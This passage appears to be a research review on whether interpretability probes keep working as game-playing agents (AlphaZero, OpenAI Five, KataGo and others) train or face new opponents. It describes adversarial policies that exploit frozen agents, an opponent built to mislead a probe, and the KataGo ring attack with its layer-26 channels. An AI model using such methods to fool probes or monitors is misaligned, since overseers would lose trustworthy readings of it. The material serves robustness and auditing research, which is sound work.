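The researchers tested every checkpoint on the same positions from human games, so any change in a probe's score had to come from the network. If they had used AlphaZero's own games, the score could also have changed because the agent's play produced different positions. But human games may differ from the positions AlphaZero met in training, so the scores don't establish how well the probes could detect a concept in the agent's own games.

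### When concepts appeared and when they began to matter

Probes for Stockfish's overall evaluation of a position performed poorly for the first 16,000 steps, then improved quickly and levelled off at about 128,000 steps. From 64,000 steps onwards, r² was above 0.75 after the tenth layer. Many other concepts became easier to decode from around 32,000 steps, while the agent was settling on recognisable openings.

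A high probe score doesn't always mean that the network has learned something. Probes could recover the number of pieces on each side at every layer throughout training, and even before it began, because the input lists the pieces. These scores don't show whether the network's evaluations depended on the piece counts.

To study that question, McGrath and colleagues fitted a second model at each checkpoint. It predicts the network's value output from six Stockfish concepts:

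predicted value = tanh(w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + w₆c₆ + b)

The c's are the concepts, each divided by its standard deviation so that their weights are comparable, and tanh limits the total to between −1 and 1. A large weight means that the network's evaluation varies strongly with that concept. Material (the total worth of the pieces) gained weight from about 16,000 steps, and king safety, threats and mobility followed from about 32,000. Space, a measure of safe central squares, gained weight late, and its weight stayed small.

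Former world champion Vladimir Kramnik provided a partial check by studying 100 games between each pair of successive checkpoints before seeing these results. He attributed the 32,000-step version's wins over the 16,000-step one to a better grasp of material. He saw king safety as the main difference between 32,000 and 64,000 steps, and again between 64,000 and 128,000. This order agrees with the fitted weights and suggests that the agent's handling of king safety kept improving well after the concept first gained weight.

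Both kinds of evidence are correlational. The value model uses the board and the network's output but not the activations in between, so it can't identify which internal quantity produced the evaluation. Still, it suggests that a probe for king safety could stay accurate between two checkpoints while the importance of king safety to the agent's evaluation changed greatly.

The layer where a concept is easiest to read also varies. In well-trained versions of AlphaZero, probes for threats and for the difference in piece counts did best at an early layer and much worse at later ones. McGrath and colleagues suggest that the network uses these quantities in intermediate calculations, then discards them or stores them in a form that a linear probe can't read. An auditor who had settled on a late layer could refit the probe, see it fail, and wrongly conclude that the network had lost the concept.

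### Whether a second run learns the same concepts

McGrath and colleagues repeated the probing on a second AlphaZero, trained from a different random start. They say concepts developed in a remarkably consistent way across the two runs, and they show corresponding plots for each, but they don't measure how closely the plots agree. The result favours the prediction that the game itself forces agents to represent certain things. But because the researchers fitted new probes to the second network, the result doesn't show whether the two networks used the same directions to represent concepts. McCann's separately trained language models used different directions.

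Networks that shared concepts did not play identically. The clearest example is the Ruy Lopez, a standard opening in which Black has two main third moves. After a million training steps, two of four separately trained networks gave the Berlin defence, a knight move, probabilities of 93% and 89%. The other two gave it 6% and 8%, and gave a pawn move 89% and 86%. In chess theory, the two moves are about equally good, so self-play put little pressure on the networks to prefer one over the other.

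This suggests that someone auditing a population of agents can reasonably use the concepts found in one agent as a starting point for the next. It is weaker evidence that a probe trained on one agent would work on another, and it is no evidence that the agents will make the same choice when two options are equally good.

### Play that improved before the probes did

In Hex, two players take turns filling cells on a board of hexagons, and each tries to connect a different pair of opposite sides. Beginners learn patterns such as the bridge, in which two pieces share two empty neighbouring cells. If the opponent fills one, the player can fill the other to connect the pieces. In *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance*, Lovering, Forde and colleagues (2022) looked for nine such patterns in 21 checkpoints of an AlphaZero-style agent, and also tested whether the agent could use them.

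The probing experiments used 2,500 generated boards for each pattern, some containing the pattern and others with the same pieces scattered at random. Each probe was compared with a control probe trained on boards whose cells had been shuffled in a consistent way. The shuffled boards hold the same information but make no sense as Hex positions, so the gap between the two probes' accuracies, called selectivity, reflects what the network has learned about the game.

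To test behaviour, the researchers built 100 boards per pattern on which the agent would win if it completed the pattern correctly and lose otherwise. Performance on these tests began to improve about halfway through training, and the probes improved later. Their explanation is that the search first discovers a pattern by looking ahead, and the network then comes to represent the pattern as it learns to predict the search's moves.

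The timing may be unreliable for two reasons. Lovering and colleagues dated an improvement from the first checkpoint that was 5% above the starting level, and a rise of that size may not mean the same thing for a probe as for a pass rate. The probe boards also contained randomly placed pieces, in arrangements that might never occur in real games, so the network could have represented the pattern earlier in realistic positions. The researchers did not intervene on the activations, and they note that their results don't show that the representations caused the play.

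If this explanation is right, an audit of the network alone can miss an ability that the whole agent already has, so failing to read a concept from the network would be poor evidence that the agent can't act on it.

The Hex agent was also slow to learn patterns that made no difference to its results. A dead cell is one that can't affect the outcome, whoever fills it, so a good human player never moves there. At the end of training, the agent still made such moves in 25% of the tests, and probes for these patterns had lower selectivity. A wasted move doesn't change the result of a game that is already won, so training didn't discourage it. The same reasoning applies to any feature that an auditor cares about but the game doesn't reward.

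### Concepts that levelled off and concepts that kept developing

When an agent stops improving, its internal representations might also settle. In *Reinforcement Learning in an Adaptable Chess Environment for Detecting Human-understandable Concepts*, Hammersborg and Strümke (2022) trained agents on two small chess variants and tracked four concepts in each. The agent on a 4×5 board trained for 100 rounds of 250 games, and the one on a 6×6 board trained for 400 rounds of 500 games.

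The 4×5 agent came to represent a material advantage first. A threat to the opponent's queen became readable after about 30 rounds and a possible checkmate after about 50. All four curves levelled off at around 100 rounds. By then the agent drew nearly all its games, and a complete search of the game had shown that perfect play leads to a draw. Hammersborg and Strümke write that the curves stay flat even if training continues. But they also give 100 rounds as the length of this agent's training, so it's unclear how much training after the levelling-off their claim covers.

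The 6×6 agent kept developing its concepts throughout training, even after it had found a winning style of play. This is limited evidence that an agent's representations can keep changing after its play appears to have settled. Probes could also detect material advantage and possible checkmates in this network before any training. Hammersborg and Strümke attribute this to the network's larger size and to connections that carry the input forward through the layers.

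One of the four concepts, whether the player is in check, remained hard to read in the 4×5 agent, even though that agent played almost perfectly. The 6×6 agent learned to represent it. Human players regard check as basic, so an auditor could easily have assumed that every competent agent would represent it.

OpenAI Five, the Dota 2 agent, showed a similar contrast within a single agent's training. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2021) reports that the agent played its latest version in 80% of its training games and older versions in the rest. The training system released a new version after every 32 updates to the weights. In *Long-Term Planning and Situational Awareness in OpenAI Five*, Raiman, Zhang and Wolski (2019) tested whether the agent's memory contained information about events up to a few minutes ahead.

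OpenAI trained small neural networks, called decoders, to read OpenAI Five's memory and predict events such as the destruction of a building. The target value for each prediction is 1 if the event is about to happen, and it is multiplied by 1 − 1/900 for each step further away. OpenAI Five took 7.5 steps per second, so an event 30 seconds ahead is 225 steps away and has a target of (1 − 1/900)²²⁵, or about 0.78. The target is about 0.47 for an event 90 seconds ahead, and 0 if the event never happens.

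Predictions of the agent's own team destroying enemy buildings peaked by version 10,000. Predictions of the enemy destroying the team's buildings kept improving through version 56,000, the last one tested. If both results reflect the agent's memory, the agent kept acquiring information about its opponents long after information about its own team's objectives had stopped becoming easier to read. This would make sense because each team sees only part of the map and has to infer much of what the other is doing.

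However, the games used for testing may also have changed. Raiman and colleagues scored the decoders on 1,000 self-play games and don't say whether every version was tested on the same games. If each version played its own games, later opponents might have attacked in more predictable ways. The decoders were also non-linear, so they could have done some of the inference themselves.

A prediction of the agent's plan also depends on what its opponent is doing. In a match against the human world champions, the decoder predicted that OpenAI Five would attack a particular tower. When an enemy player came to defend it, the decoder stopped predicting a continued attack. The weights hadn't changed, so the prediction changed because the situation did. An auditor who saw the decoder stop predicting an attack against a new opponent would need to rule out a similar change in the situation before concluding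 that the decoder had failed.

Raiman and colleagues replayed one match against the champions through successive versions of a newly trained agent to track its predictions of which team would win. Early versions were less confident, and later ones approached the predictions of the original OpenAI Five. The two training runs therefore produced similar predictions about the same game, although this doesn't show that they computed them in the same way.

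OpenAI Five represented each possible action by a learned vector. The researchers also measured, without a probe, the cosine of the angle between the vectors of actions with similar effects. These vectors started out nearly unrelated, became more alike during training, and stopped converging after about 30,000 steps. Rotating all the vectors together would leave the angles unchanged, so relations between directions could stay valid where a frozen probe fails. The angles can't show whether the agent uses the similarity to choose its actions.

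Long training runs pose a further problem for frozen probes, because developers sometimes alter the network. Berner and colleagues describe more than 20 such operations, which they call surgery, over the ten months of OpenAI Five's training. They changed the inputs or enlarged layers while trying to preserve the agent's skill. In the simplest case, the new network gave exactly the same action probabilities as the old one for every input. A probe trained on the old layer has too few weights for an enlarged one, so it can't run without modification, even when the agent plays just as it did before.

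### Knowledge that moved into a single neuron

In *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*, Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2018) followed 30 agents that trained as a population on Capture the Flag, a video game in which two teams try to carry each other's flag back to their own base. In each training game, four agents of roughly equal skill played in teams of two on a newly generated map.

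To test which facts could be read from the internal state of one of these agents, the researchers wrote 40 yes-or-no questions, such as whether the agent was holding the flag. They asked each question about five moments, from the recent past to the near future, for a total of 200 facts. They trained a linear probe for each fact on the agent's internal state, using 4.5 million game situations, and repeated the analysis at several points in training. Facts about the agent's own base became readable first, followed by facts about the opponents' base and picking up the flag. Facts about tagging opponents and the teammate's situation became readable later.

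They also looked for single neurons whose activation was enough to answer a yes-or-no question. For each question, they picked the neuron and cut-off value that best separated "yes" from "no", and counted the result as a success if the answer was right more than 97% of the time. After 45,000 games, information about whether a teammate held the flag was spread over many of the agent's neurons. By about 200,000 games, a single neuron represented it.

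A refitted probe could read the fact at both stages, but a description of how the network stored it at one stage would have been wrong at the other. An auditor would have found no single neuron that held the information at 45,000 games, but one did by 200,000. A probe fitted at the earlier stage and then frozen might or might not have kept working, depending on how much weight it gave that neuron. Jaderberg and colleagues did not test this, nor did they switch the neuron off to see whether the agent relied on it.

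The later form, in which a single neuron represents the fact, may be more durable because most networks apply non-linear functions to each neuron separately. This makes it harder to rotate the fact out of that neuron without changing the computation. Measurements would be needed to show whether the neuron kept its role until the end of training.

The frequency of some of the agent's behaviours rose and fell during training. The researchers sorted two-second stretches of play into 32 types and counted how often each occurred at different points in training. Following a teammate became common midway through and then mostly disappeared, while defending the home base became more common again towards the end. For these counts, pairs of identical agents played against the same scripted opponents at every stage, so the changes came from the agents themselves, though an agent's teammate changed along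 with it.

During training, AlphaZero also briefly favoured moving its queen's pawn after each side had advanced its king's pawn two squares, then switched to a knight move. In both cases, a finding tied to the abandoned behaviour would have held for only part of training.

A probe also becomes harder to test when the behaviour it predicts disappears. Suppose an auditor has a probe for "about to follow the teammate" and the agent almost stops following. The auditor then has few positive examples for measuring the old probe's accuracy or training a new one. The agent may have lost the representation, or kept it and stopped acting on it. Which of these happened becomes important again if the behaviour later returns, as base defence did.

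Population training can also replace an agent outright. In Jaderberg and colleagues' method, the system regularly compared pairs of agents, and a clearly weaker agent copied the stronger one's weights. An auditor's earlier findings about the weaker agent then no longer describe the network that carries its name. The two networks are identical at the moment of copying, so findings about the stronger agent also apply to the new copy at that point, but the auditor can use this only with a record of which agents copied which.

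The agents' incentives also changed during training. Each agent had its own internal rewards for events in the game, which the method adjusted according to which agents won. The reward for picking up the flag started large and later shrank, while the reward for tagging an opponent and the penalty for conceding a flag roughly doubled. A representation that helped an agent earn its rewards early on could therefore become less useful later, even in the same game against the same opponents.

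### How the choice of opponents affects what a probe can read

*Does DQN really learn?* (He, Rammohan and colleagues, 2022) compared Pong agents trained against different kinds of opponent. One agent trained against the game's built-in opponent. A second faced opponents drawn at random from its own five most recent saved versions. A third belonged to a chain in which each new agent trained against its predecessor until it won comfortably.

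The researchers then trained a linear probe on the last hidden layer of each network to predict how high up the board the ball would land on the agent's side.

| Training opponent | Mean squared error | R² |
|---|---|---|
| Built-in opponent | 277 | 0.41 |
| Pool of past selves | 212 | 0.55 |
| Chain of predecessors | 202 | 0.57 |

The root-mean-square error was about 17 pixels for the first agent and 14 for the third, on a board 82 pixels high. The first agent, which faced the built-in opponent, had trained the longest, so more training doesn't explain the third agent's lower error. The first agent had learned a "kill shot" that its opponent could never return, so it may have had less need to predict where the ball would go.

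The published figures suggest that the researchers tested every agent's probe on the same frames, or very similar ones. R² is 1 minus the ratio of the mean squared error to the variance of the landing position, so the published R² and error values imply a variance, which is about 470 in all three cases. Testing each probe on frames from that agent's own games would have been a problem, since some agents might play in ways that make the ball easier to predict.

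The Pong result supports the prediction that varied opponents push an agent towards representing the actual state of the game, but the support is thin. He and colleagues probed only one network per training method, and the gap between 0.55 and 0.57 is too small to rank the pool and the chain. They also compared different networks rather than following one through training. The figures therefore show that the choice of opponents can affect how readable a concept is, but they don't show whether a probe remains valid when the opponents change.

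Results from Capture the Flag suggest the same thing. A probe for whether both flags were away from their bases reached an AUC of 91% on the population-trained agent, compared with 70% on an agent trained by self-play. But the two agents also differed in architecture and rewards, so the gap may not be due to their opponents.

### Which studies held the test inputs fixed

A comparison between checkpoints can separate the effects of new weights and new inputs only if it holds one of them constant. The studies differ in whether they do this.

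| Study | Networks compared | Probes | Test inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| McGrath and colleagues (chess) | Checkpoints over a million steps, in two runs | Linear, refitted at each checkpoint | The same human positions throughout |
| Lovering and colleagues (Hex) | 21 checkpoints | Linear, apparently refitted | Generated boards that don't depend on the agent's play |
| Hammersborg and Strümke (small-board chess) | Checkpoints of two agents | Linear, apparently refitted | Positions pooled from games among all checkpoints |
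| Jaderberg and colleagues (Capture the Flag) | Several points over 450,000 games | Linear, apparently refitted | Not specified for the 200 facts |
| Raiman and colleagues (Dota 2) | Versions up to 56,000 | Non-linear, apparently refitted | Not specified for objectives; one fixed match for win predictions |
| He and colleagues (Pong) | One network per training method | Linear, one per network | Probably the same or similar frames |

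The chess and Hex studies provide the best evidence about the effect of changing weights, because their test inputs don't depend on the agent. For the same reason, they can't show what happens when a new opponent leads the agent into unfamiliar positions. Hammersborg and Strümke found a useful compromise: they pooled positions from games among all their checkpoints, so they could test every network on the same data and still include situations that arose at different stages of training.

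McGrath and colleagues could have tested every probe on every other checkpoint without new labels or further training, because they already had a probe for each checkpoint and each checkpoint's activations on the same labelled positions. The results would fill a grid like Cliff and Miller's, with the probe's checkpoint on one axis and the network's on the other. High scores near the diagonal and low ones elsewhere would mean that probes gradually stop working as the network trains. High scores across a large block would mean that the representation had stabilised for that period.

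Such a grid would still measure only transfer. Testing causal validity would require interventions at each checkpoint, and McGrath and colleagues discuss why these are difficult in chess. For example, altering the activations that signal a possible queen capture could put the network into a state that no real position produces, and its output might then be meaningless. Bush and colleagues redirected a Sokoban agent's plan by altering its activations, so such interventions can work, at least in a simpler game without an opponent.

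### Describing a concept by examples

Unlike a probe's weights, a collection of chess positions does not depend on one network's coordinates. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) used positions to convey concepts they had found in AlphaZero that human players might not already know.

They represented each concept as a vector in AlphaZero's activations. They chose the vector with the smallest sum of absolute values that met a set of constraints, so that it depended on as few activations as possible. For concepts that explain a plan lasting several moves, they used AlphaZero's search as well as its network. They then discarded concepts that contained nothing new compared with human games, or that they could not teach to another AI agent that had not already learned them.

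The researchers collected positions that illustrated each concept that passed both filters. In one position, most players would capture with a rook, but AlphaZero moves its queen back to regroup on the other side of the board. Four leading grandmasters tried to solve such positions, studied AlphaZero's moves, and then tried more positions. All four improved at finding the moves AlphaZero would choose.

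This transfer differs from that of a frozen probe because the grandmasters share no coordinates with AlphaZero. The ability to recognise similar positions and respond in a similar way carried over. This doesn't show that the grandmasters, or an AI agent taught from the same material, represent the concept as AlphaZero does.

An auditor could use the same idea to carry a finding from one checkpoint to the next. Along with the vector, the auditor would store the inputs that define the concept, then run them through the later network and compute a new vector from its activations. This works well for a concept such as king safety, which depends only on the position, so the old labels stay correct. Labels for a concept such as "the agent plans to attack" may become wrong, because the new agent may defend in a position where the old agent was preparing an attack. The auditor would therefore have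 to let the new agent play from each stored position and label it again.

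## Evidence from giving a trained agent a new opponent

The best checkpoint studies kept the test positions fixed, so that only the network's weights changed. In other experiments, researchers freeze a trained agent's weights and replace its opponent, so any change in the agent's activations has to come from the situations the new opponent creates.

Most of these opponents are adversarial policies, agents that learn to beat one particular victim rather than to play well in general. They lead the victim into positions it rarely or never met in self-play, so they are a severe test of anything learned from ordinary games. In Go, one victim's developer then trained it against its attackers, and the attackers trained again. This is the closest known case of an internal finding followed by adaptation on both sides.

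### Robots that lose to an opponent lying on the ground

In *Adversarial Policies* (2019), Gleave, Dennis and colleagues attacked agents that control simulated robots. In one contest, a humanoid runner tries to cross a finish line while another humanoid tries to stop it. An earlier team had trained these agents by self-play for at least 680 million time steps, against randomly chosen old versions of their opponents. Gleave and colleagues froze the runner and trained a new blocker against it for 20 million steps, rewarding the blocker only for winning.

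The new blocker never stood up. It lay contorted on the ground, and the runner fell over without any contact. This blocker won 86% of its games, compared with 47% for the ordinary blocker.

To find out why, the researchers replaced the runner's information about its opponent's position with a fixed value. This "masked" runner beat the fallen blocker 99% of the time, but did worse than before against the ordinary blocker. So the fallen blocker had won because of what the runner observed, not by getting in its way.

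The researchers then compared the runner's activations against different opponents. Its policy network had two hidden layers of 64 units, which gave 128 numbers at each time step. They recorded these for 20,000 steps per opponent and fitted a density model, called a Gaussian mixture, to the data from one normal opponent:

p(x) = π₁N(x; μ₁, Σ₁) + … + π₂₀N(x; μ₂₀, Σ₂₀)

Each N is a normal distribution with its own mean μ and covariance Σ, and the weights π add up to 1. A high p(x) means that activations near x are common in games against that opponent. The researchers repeated the analysis for victims in the other contests.

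The adversarial policy produced the least likely activations of any opponent. In most contests, activations from play against normal opponents that the model had not seen were almost as likely as those in fresh data from the original opponent. An opponent that moved at random produced activations only slightly more likely than the adversarial policy did, yet it beat the runner less than 1% of the time. Unusual activations alone were therefore not enough to make the runner lose.

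### What unusual activations mean for a probe

If an auditor trains a probe on normal games, its measured accuracy applies only to the region of activations those games cover. The probe would have to work outside that region against the fallen blocker. It wouldn't necessarily fail there, because a linear probe reads only one direction, while the density model responds to all 128.

The drop in average log-density can be a poor guide to how much a shift in activations affects a probe. Suppose the normal activations form a single Gaussian cloud with independent noise of standard deviation 1 in each of the 128 directions. A shift then lowers the average log-density by half its squared length. Moving the activations by half a standard deviation in every direction lowers it by 16 (128 × 0.5² ÷ 2), but a probe that reads one of those directions has its input shifted by only half a standard deviation.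 Moving them by three standard deviations along the probe's own direction lowers the log-density by just 4.5, although it could make most of the probe's answers wrong.

A density model is a poor guide to whether a particular probe still works. In sumo wrestling between humanoids, normal opponents that were not used to fit the model produced activations as unlikely as those produced by the random opponent. An auditor who distrusted a probe whenever the density was low would have rejected it in ordinary matches. Gleave and colleagues trained no probes, so their experiment shows that the activations changed, but not how the change affected any concept encoded in them.

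The researchers also tried to defend the runner by training it against the fallen blocker. This cut that blocker's win rate from 87% to about 10%, but the runner lost its ability to play against the normal blocker. Training against both reduced this loss. The researchers then trained new attackers, which beat the retrained runners at least as often as the first attacker had beaten the original. The new attackers used a different method, lying where the runner would trip over them. The activation analysis covered only the original victims, so it can't show whether defensive training brought the runner's activations back into their usual range.

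### An opponent that tries to confuse the probe

Balogh and Jelasity (2026) ran a more direct test using chess. In *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, they trained 24 small language models to continue records of chess games. Each model had a linear probe that read the positions of the pieces from its last layer. They then froze the models and made them play Black against several opponents, each using a different method to provoke an illegal move.

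One opponent chose the legal move that would make the probe's prediction of the board least accurate. This should have been an effective way to cause mistakes if the model relied on the information the probe was reading. Another opponent looked for the move after which the model gave the highest probability to an illegal reply.

The second opponent provoked an illegal move in 97% of games against an ordinary model trained on ten million random games. The opponent that attacked the probe did so in 54% of games, compared with 67% for an opponent that moved at random. Only 14% of the illegal moves it provoked would have been legal on the probe's version of the board. In the other cases, the probe's board was accurate enough to show that the move was illegal, but the model played it anyway.

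In these cases the frozen probe still gave useful information against a hostile opponent, but the model's moves didn't appear to depend on that information. An auditor who checked only the probe would have concluded that the model still understood the position.

Balogh and Jelasity also found that the changes to the last layer that would most reduce the probe's error were almost at right angles to those that would most improve the model's predictions. This is weaker evidence, because two random directions in a layer of 768 activations are nearly at right angles too. The finding is also limited to the last layer, after which little computation remains, so the model might use a board representation in an earlier layer, as OthelloGPT did. These models also learned from game records and were never trained to win.

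The results show that the choice of starting positions can matter a lot even when the weights are fixed. Against a model trained on 16 million human games, the strongest opponent provoked an illegal move in about 39% of games that began with familiar openings and 86% of games that began with 60 random moves.

### The first attack on KataGo

Go is a better test of co-adaptation because both sides kept learning. In Go, two players take turns placing stones to surround territory. A player captures a connected group of enemy stones by filling all its liberties, which are the empty points next to it.

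*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) describes an attack on KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. Like AlphaZero, KataGo learned by self-play and combines a neural network with search. The number of "visits" measures how much it searches before each move.

The attackers started from random weights and trained against frozen copies of KataGo. They could run KataGo's network on any position but could not see its weights. When an attacker searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. Each attacker faced early KataGo checkpoints first and moved on to stronger ones as it improved.

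The first attacker won by exploiting the scoring rules. It secured one corner of the board and left a few stones scattered through the area that KataGo controlled. KataGo then passed as if the game were over, and the attacker ended the game by passing too. Under the computer Go rules that KataGo used, an area that still contains enemy stones earns nothing, so the attacker's small corner was enough to win. The attacker won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search, after training with 0.13% as much computing power as KataGo.

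Wang and colleagues blocked the trick with a fixed rule that let KataGo pass only when all its remaining legal moves were inside its own secure territory. The attacker then lost all 1,000 test games.

The rule stopped KataGo from passing early but left the network's weights unchanged. If a researcher had found the circuit that made the network favour passing, that circuit would still have been there, even though watching the games would have suggested that the flaw was gone.

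### The cyclic attack

Wang and colleagues then trained another attacker against KataGo with the passing rule in place. This attacker won all 1,048 games against KataGo without search, and 95.7% of 1,052 games against KataGo with 4,096 visits per move, which makes KataGo much stronger than the best human players. Even with ten million visits per move and no passing rule, KataGo lost 72% of 50 games.

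This attacker first builds a small group that looks lost. KataGo surrounds it with a large ring of its own stones. The attacker then gradually surrounds the ring and captures it. Someone who had played Go for a few months could see the danger and save the ring. The attacker loses to amateurs, so its success against KataGo is an example of an intransitive cycle.

In these games, KataGo's estimate of who was winning typically put its own chance above 99% until just before the capture, often until one move before. This estimate is similar to a frozen probe, because the last part of the network computes it from earlier activations and was trained to fit the results of self-play games. It had far more training data than an auditor's probe would have, but it still failed badly against an opponent that produced positions outside those data. A probe for "this group is safe" trained on ordinary games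 could plausibly fail in the same way. Wang and colleagues did not test whether a new probe could have detected from the same activations whether the ring was safe.

David Wu, KataGo's creator, proposed an explanation based on the network's convolutional design, in which each layer mostly combines information from neighbouring points. To count the liberties of a long group, the network may pass partial counts along its stones from one layer to the next. This works for a group that branches like a tree, but in a ring the counts can travel all the way round to where they started. The network may then count the same liberties repeatedly and greatly overestimate the ring's safety.

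### Two channels at layer 26

Wang and colleagues compared pairs of nearly identical positions to locate the error inside the network. In each pair, one position contained a complete ring and the other had a small change that broke it. In one pair, taken from a real game, the positions differ in the colour of a single stone. The change doesn't affect which side is winning, which groups can survive or what the best next move is, but many versions of KataGo evaluate the two positions very differently.

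The version studied, from June 2022, has 40 blocks of layers. At each layer it computes 256 channels, each a grid with one number per point of the board. The researchers ran both positions through the network without search and subtracted one set of activations from the other at each layer. The two sets were fairly similar at layer 25, but at layer 26 two or three channels differed across the whole board, most clearly those labelled M4 and K15 in the plots. Some channels in earlier layers also differed across the whole board, but only slightly.

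They then ran the position with the complete ring through two versions of the network, the one from June 2022 and a later checkpoint that had trained to defend against the attack. The same channels stood out, and defensive training had changed them in much the same way as breaking the ring did.

The appendix gives three pairs of positions in which the change affects a ring, and one control pair in which the ring is already broken.

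| Source of the position | State of the ring | Change between the two positions | Do M4 and K15 stand out? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Built by hand | Doomed | Two stones swap colours | Yes |
| A human's game against KataGo | Doomed | One stone changes colour | Yes |
| Adapted from an attacker's game | Safe | One stone moves by one point | Yes, but more faintly |
| Adapted from the same game | Already broken | The latest stone moves | No |

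Among roughly 10,000 channels, a few were likely to stand out in any one pair by chance, but the same two were much less likely to stand out in all three. These two channels might react strongly to any change, although the control pair is evidence against that. There was only one control pair, however, and three examples can't represent the many forms a ring can take.

The comparison between networks has less support, because the published plots of layer 26 show it for only one position. They can't show whether defensive training also changed these channels on boards without a ring.

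A broader comparison used summary figures for nine checkpoints on that position. The two that had received defensive training differed from the June 2022 version more than the others did, so ordinary training probably does not fully explain the difference. But the gap grew slowly after about layer 11 and became pronounced around layers 21 and 22, so Wang and colleagues warn that layer 26 may not be where the error starts.

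The finding is also only a correlation, because nobody altered the two channels to see whether KataGo's judgement changed. One could test this by running the position with the ring through the network, replacing the activations of M4 and K15 with those from the broken-ring position, and checking whether KataGo's estimate of who is winning improves. Replacing other channels in the same way would provide a comparison. Without such a test, we can't tell whether the channels are part of the cause or a side effect of an error made elsewhere.

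It also isn't clear what the channels represent. The defended network's activations moved towards those for a broken ring, although the ring was still on the board. If the channels signalled only that a ring was present, the signal should have remained. This single position suggests that the channels reflect KataGo's misjudgement of the ring more than the ring itself. If so, a "ring detector" built from M4 in the June 2022 network could have reported no ring in the later network, and an auditor might have concluded that the later network had failed to notice the ring when it had actually judged it better.

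### Later rounds of defence and attack

In December 2022, KataGo's developer set 0.08% of its self-play games to start from ring positions, and later raised that share. Wang and colleagues tested a network from May 2023. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested networks from December 2023 and May 2024. All the attackers in this table use rings.

| KataGo network | Attacker | KataGo's visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
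|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Original | 32 | 0% (0 of 50 games) |
| May 2023 | Original, retrained | 4,096 | 47% |
| December 2023 | Retrained again | 4,096 | 65% |
| May 2024 | Same as the row above | 4,096 | 3% |
| May 2024 | Newly retrained | 4,096 | 75% |
| May 2024 | Same as the row above | 65,536 | 56% |

Each round of defence worked against the attackers whose positions KataGo had trained on, but attackers that trained further could win again. The first retrained attacker formed its ring at the side of the board instead of in a corner, and the one that beat the May 2024 network built a larger, oblong ring.

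Tseng and colleagues then ran a more systematic contest, starting from the June 2022 network. For nine rounds, they trained KataGo to beat the latest attacker, then trained the attacker to beat the new KataGo. While KataGo was training, 18% of its games were against the attacker and the rest were self-play. KataGo learned to beat each attacker more than 95% of the time when it used 256 visits. The last attacker, which KataGo had not trained against, still won 42% of its games when KataGo used 65,536 visits.

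With a moderate amount of search, each new version of KataGo could usually beat all the earlier attackers, and the attackers generally beat older versions of KataGo, so the two sides weren't simply returning to old strategies. The researchers attribute KataGo's success against earlier attackers to its training data, which still included games from every previous round. These games worked like the archives of past opponents described earlier. They preserved KataGo's ability to beat old attackers, but nobody checked whether they also preserved the mechanism behind it.

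### Attacks that fail on distant checkpoints

An attack tuned to one checkpoint often failed on others. Wang and colleagues tested successive versions of their original attacker against three KataGo checkpoints. Versions that beat the June 2022 network also did well against a checkpoint from about a quarter of the way through that network's training, but not against a much earlier one. Early versions that beat this earliest checkpoint did poorly against the other two. Retraining could also make an attacker worse against its old victim. After the original attacker trained against the defended networks of 2023, its win rate against the June 2022 network fell from 97.3% to 55.8%.

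The researchers suggest that different checkpoints have their own weaknesses. Their Go expert, who studied games from different stages of the attacker's training, offered another explanation for some of the failures. When the earliest checkpoint was far ahead, it often made simple defensive moves even when they were unnecessary, and some of these happened to save the group under attack. It didn't seem to judge the danger any better than later checkpoints, and the attacker still won some games against it. The expert looked at only five games per victim at each stage, so this explanation is a reasonable guess, not a firm result.

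A different attack supports the same explanation. Tseng and colleagues found an attacker that got the December 2023 network to give away two stones in a position where a rule against repeating earlier positions prevented it from recapturing. The attacker won 91% of its games at 512 visits but did badly against older networks. Those networks also misjudged positions from the attacker's games when KataGo's developer tested them, but the attacker couldn't reliably lead them into such positions.

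The same can happen to an interpretability finding. If an auditor tests a probe that detects a weakness by replaying an attacker against a new checkpoint, the probe may never activate because the relevant positions never arise. The auditor can avoid this by running the new checkpoint directly on stored positions from successful attacks. Those positions don't cover new traps, so a checkpoint that passes the test may still be unsafe.

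The attack transferred better when a person adapted it. The original attacker won only 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other strong Go programs. A Go expert on the team studied the attacker's games and then beat both KataGo and Leela Zero without a computer's help. The expert could apply the general idea of the ring to each opponent, while the attacker still modelled every opponent as KataGo.

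### Whether the layer-26 finding lasted

The published comparison stops at a checkpoint from early in KataGo's defensive training, so the layer-26 finding covers only one defensive step. Several more steps followed, in which the attackers changed their rings and KataGo trained on some of the new ones. Nobody appears to have tested whether M4 and K15 behaved the same way in the networks of these later rounds, even in follow-up work from 2025 or 2026.

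Part of the difficulty is that KataGo's design changed. The network that Wang and colleagues tested in May 2023 had 60 blocks and 320 channels, while the later ones had 18 blocks of a different kind and 384 channels. Channel M4 of layer 26 in the old network has no direct counterpart in the later networks, so a researcher would have to search for the relevant activations again. Even a successful search would show only that the information can be decoded from the later networks, which isn't enough to establish that the original finding transfers to them.

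The nine-round experiment offers a better opportunity. All nine defended networks descend directly from the June 2022 network and keep its design. Most can beat some attackers and lose to others. A researcher could build pairs of complete and broken rings from games against both groups of attackers and run them through every network.

If channels M4 and K15 reacted to the rings that still fooled a network but not to those it had learned to handle, they would still be a useful sign of the error. If they stopped reacting to rings that still fooled it, the finding would no longer transfer. Changing the two channels in each network would then test whether they cause the error, which nobody has established even for the first network.

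Tseng and colleagues write that KataGo's representations don't seem to generalise smoothly from one kind of ring to another. They infer this from which games KataGo won and lost, and from how the rings looked. Their explanation is plausible, but a network could also represent the new rings well and fail to use that information when choosing a move.

### Whether the weakness outlasts its mechanism

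The weakness itself lasted, which arguably matters more than what happened to the two channels. The June 2022 KataGo network misjudged large groups that form a ring, and the May 2024 network still did, despite defensive training and two changes of design. An auditor who had recorded that weakness in 2022 would still have had a useful warning two years later, but a record of only the channel numbers would not have applied to the new network.

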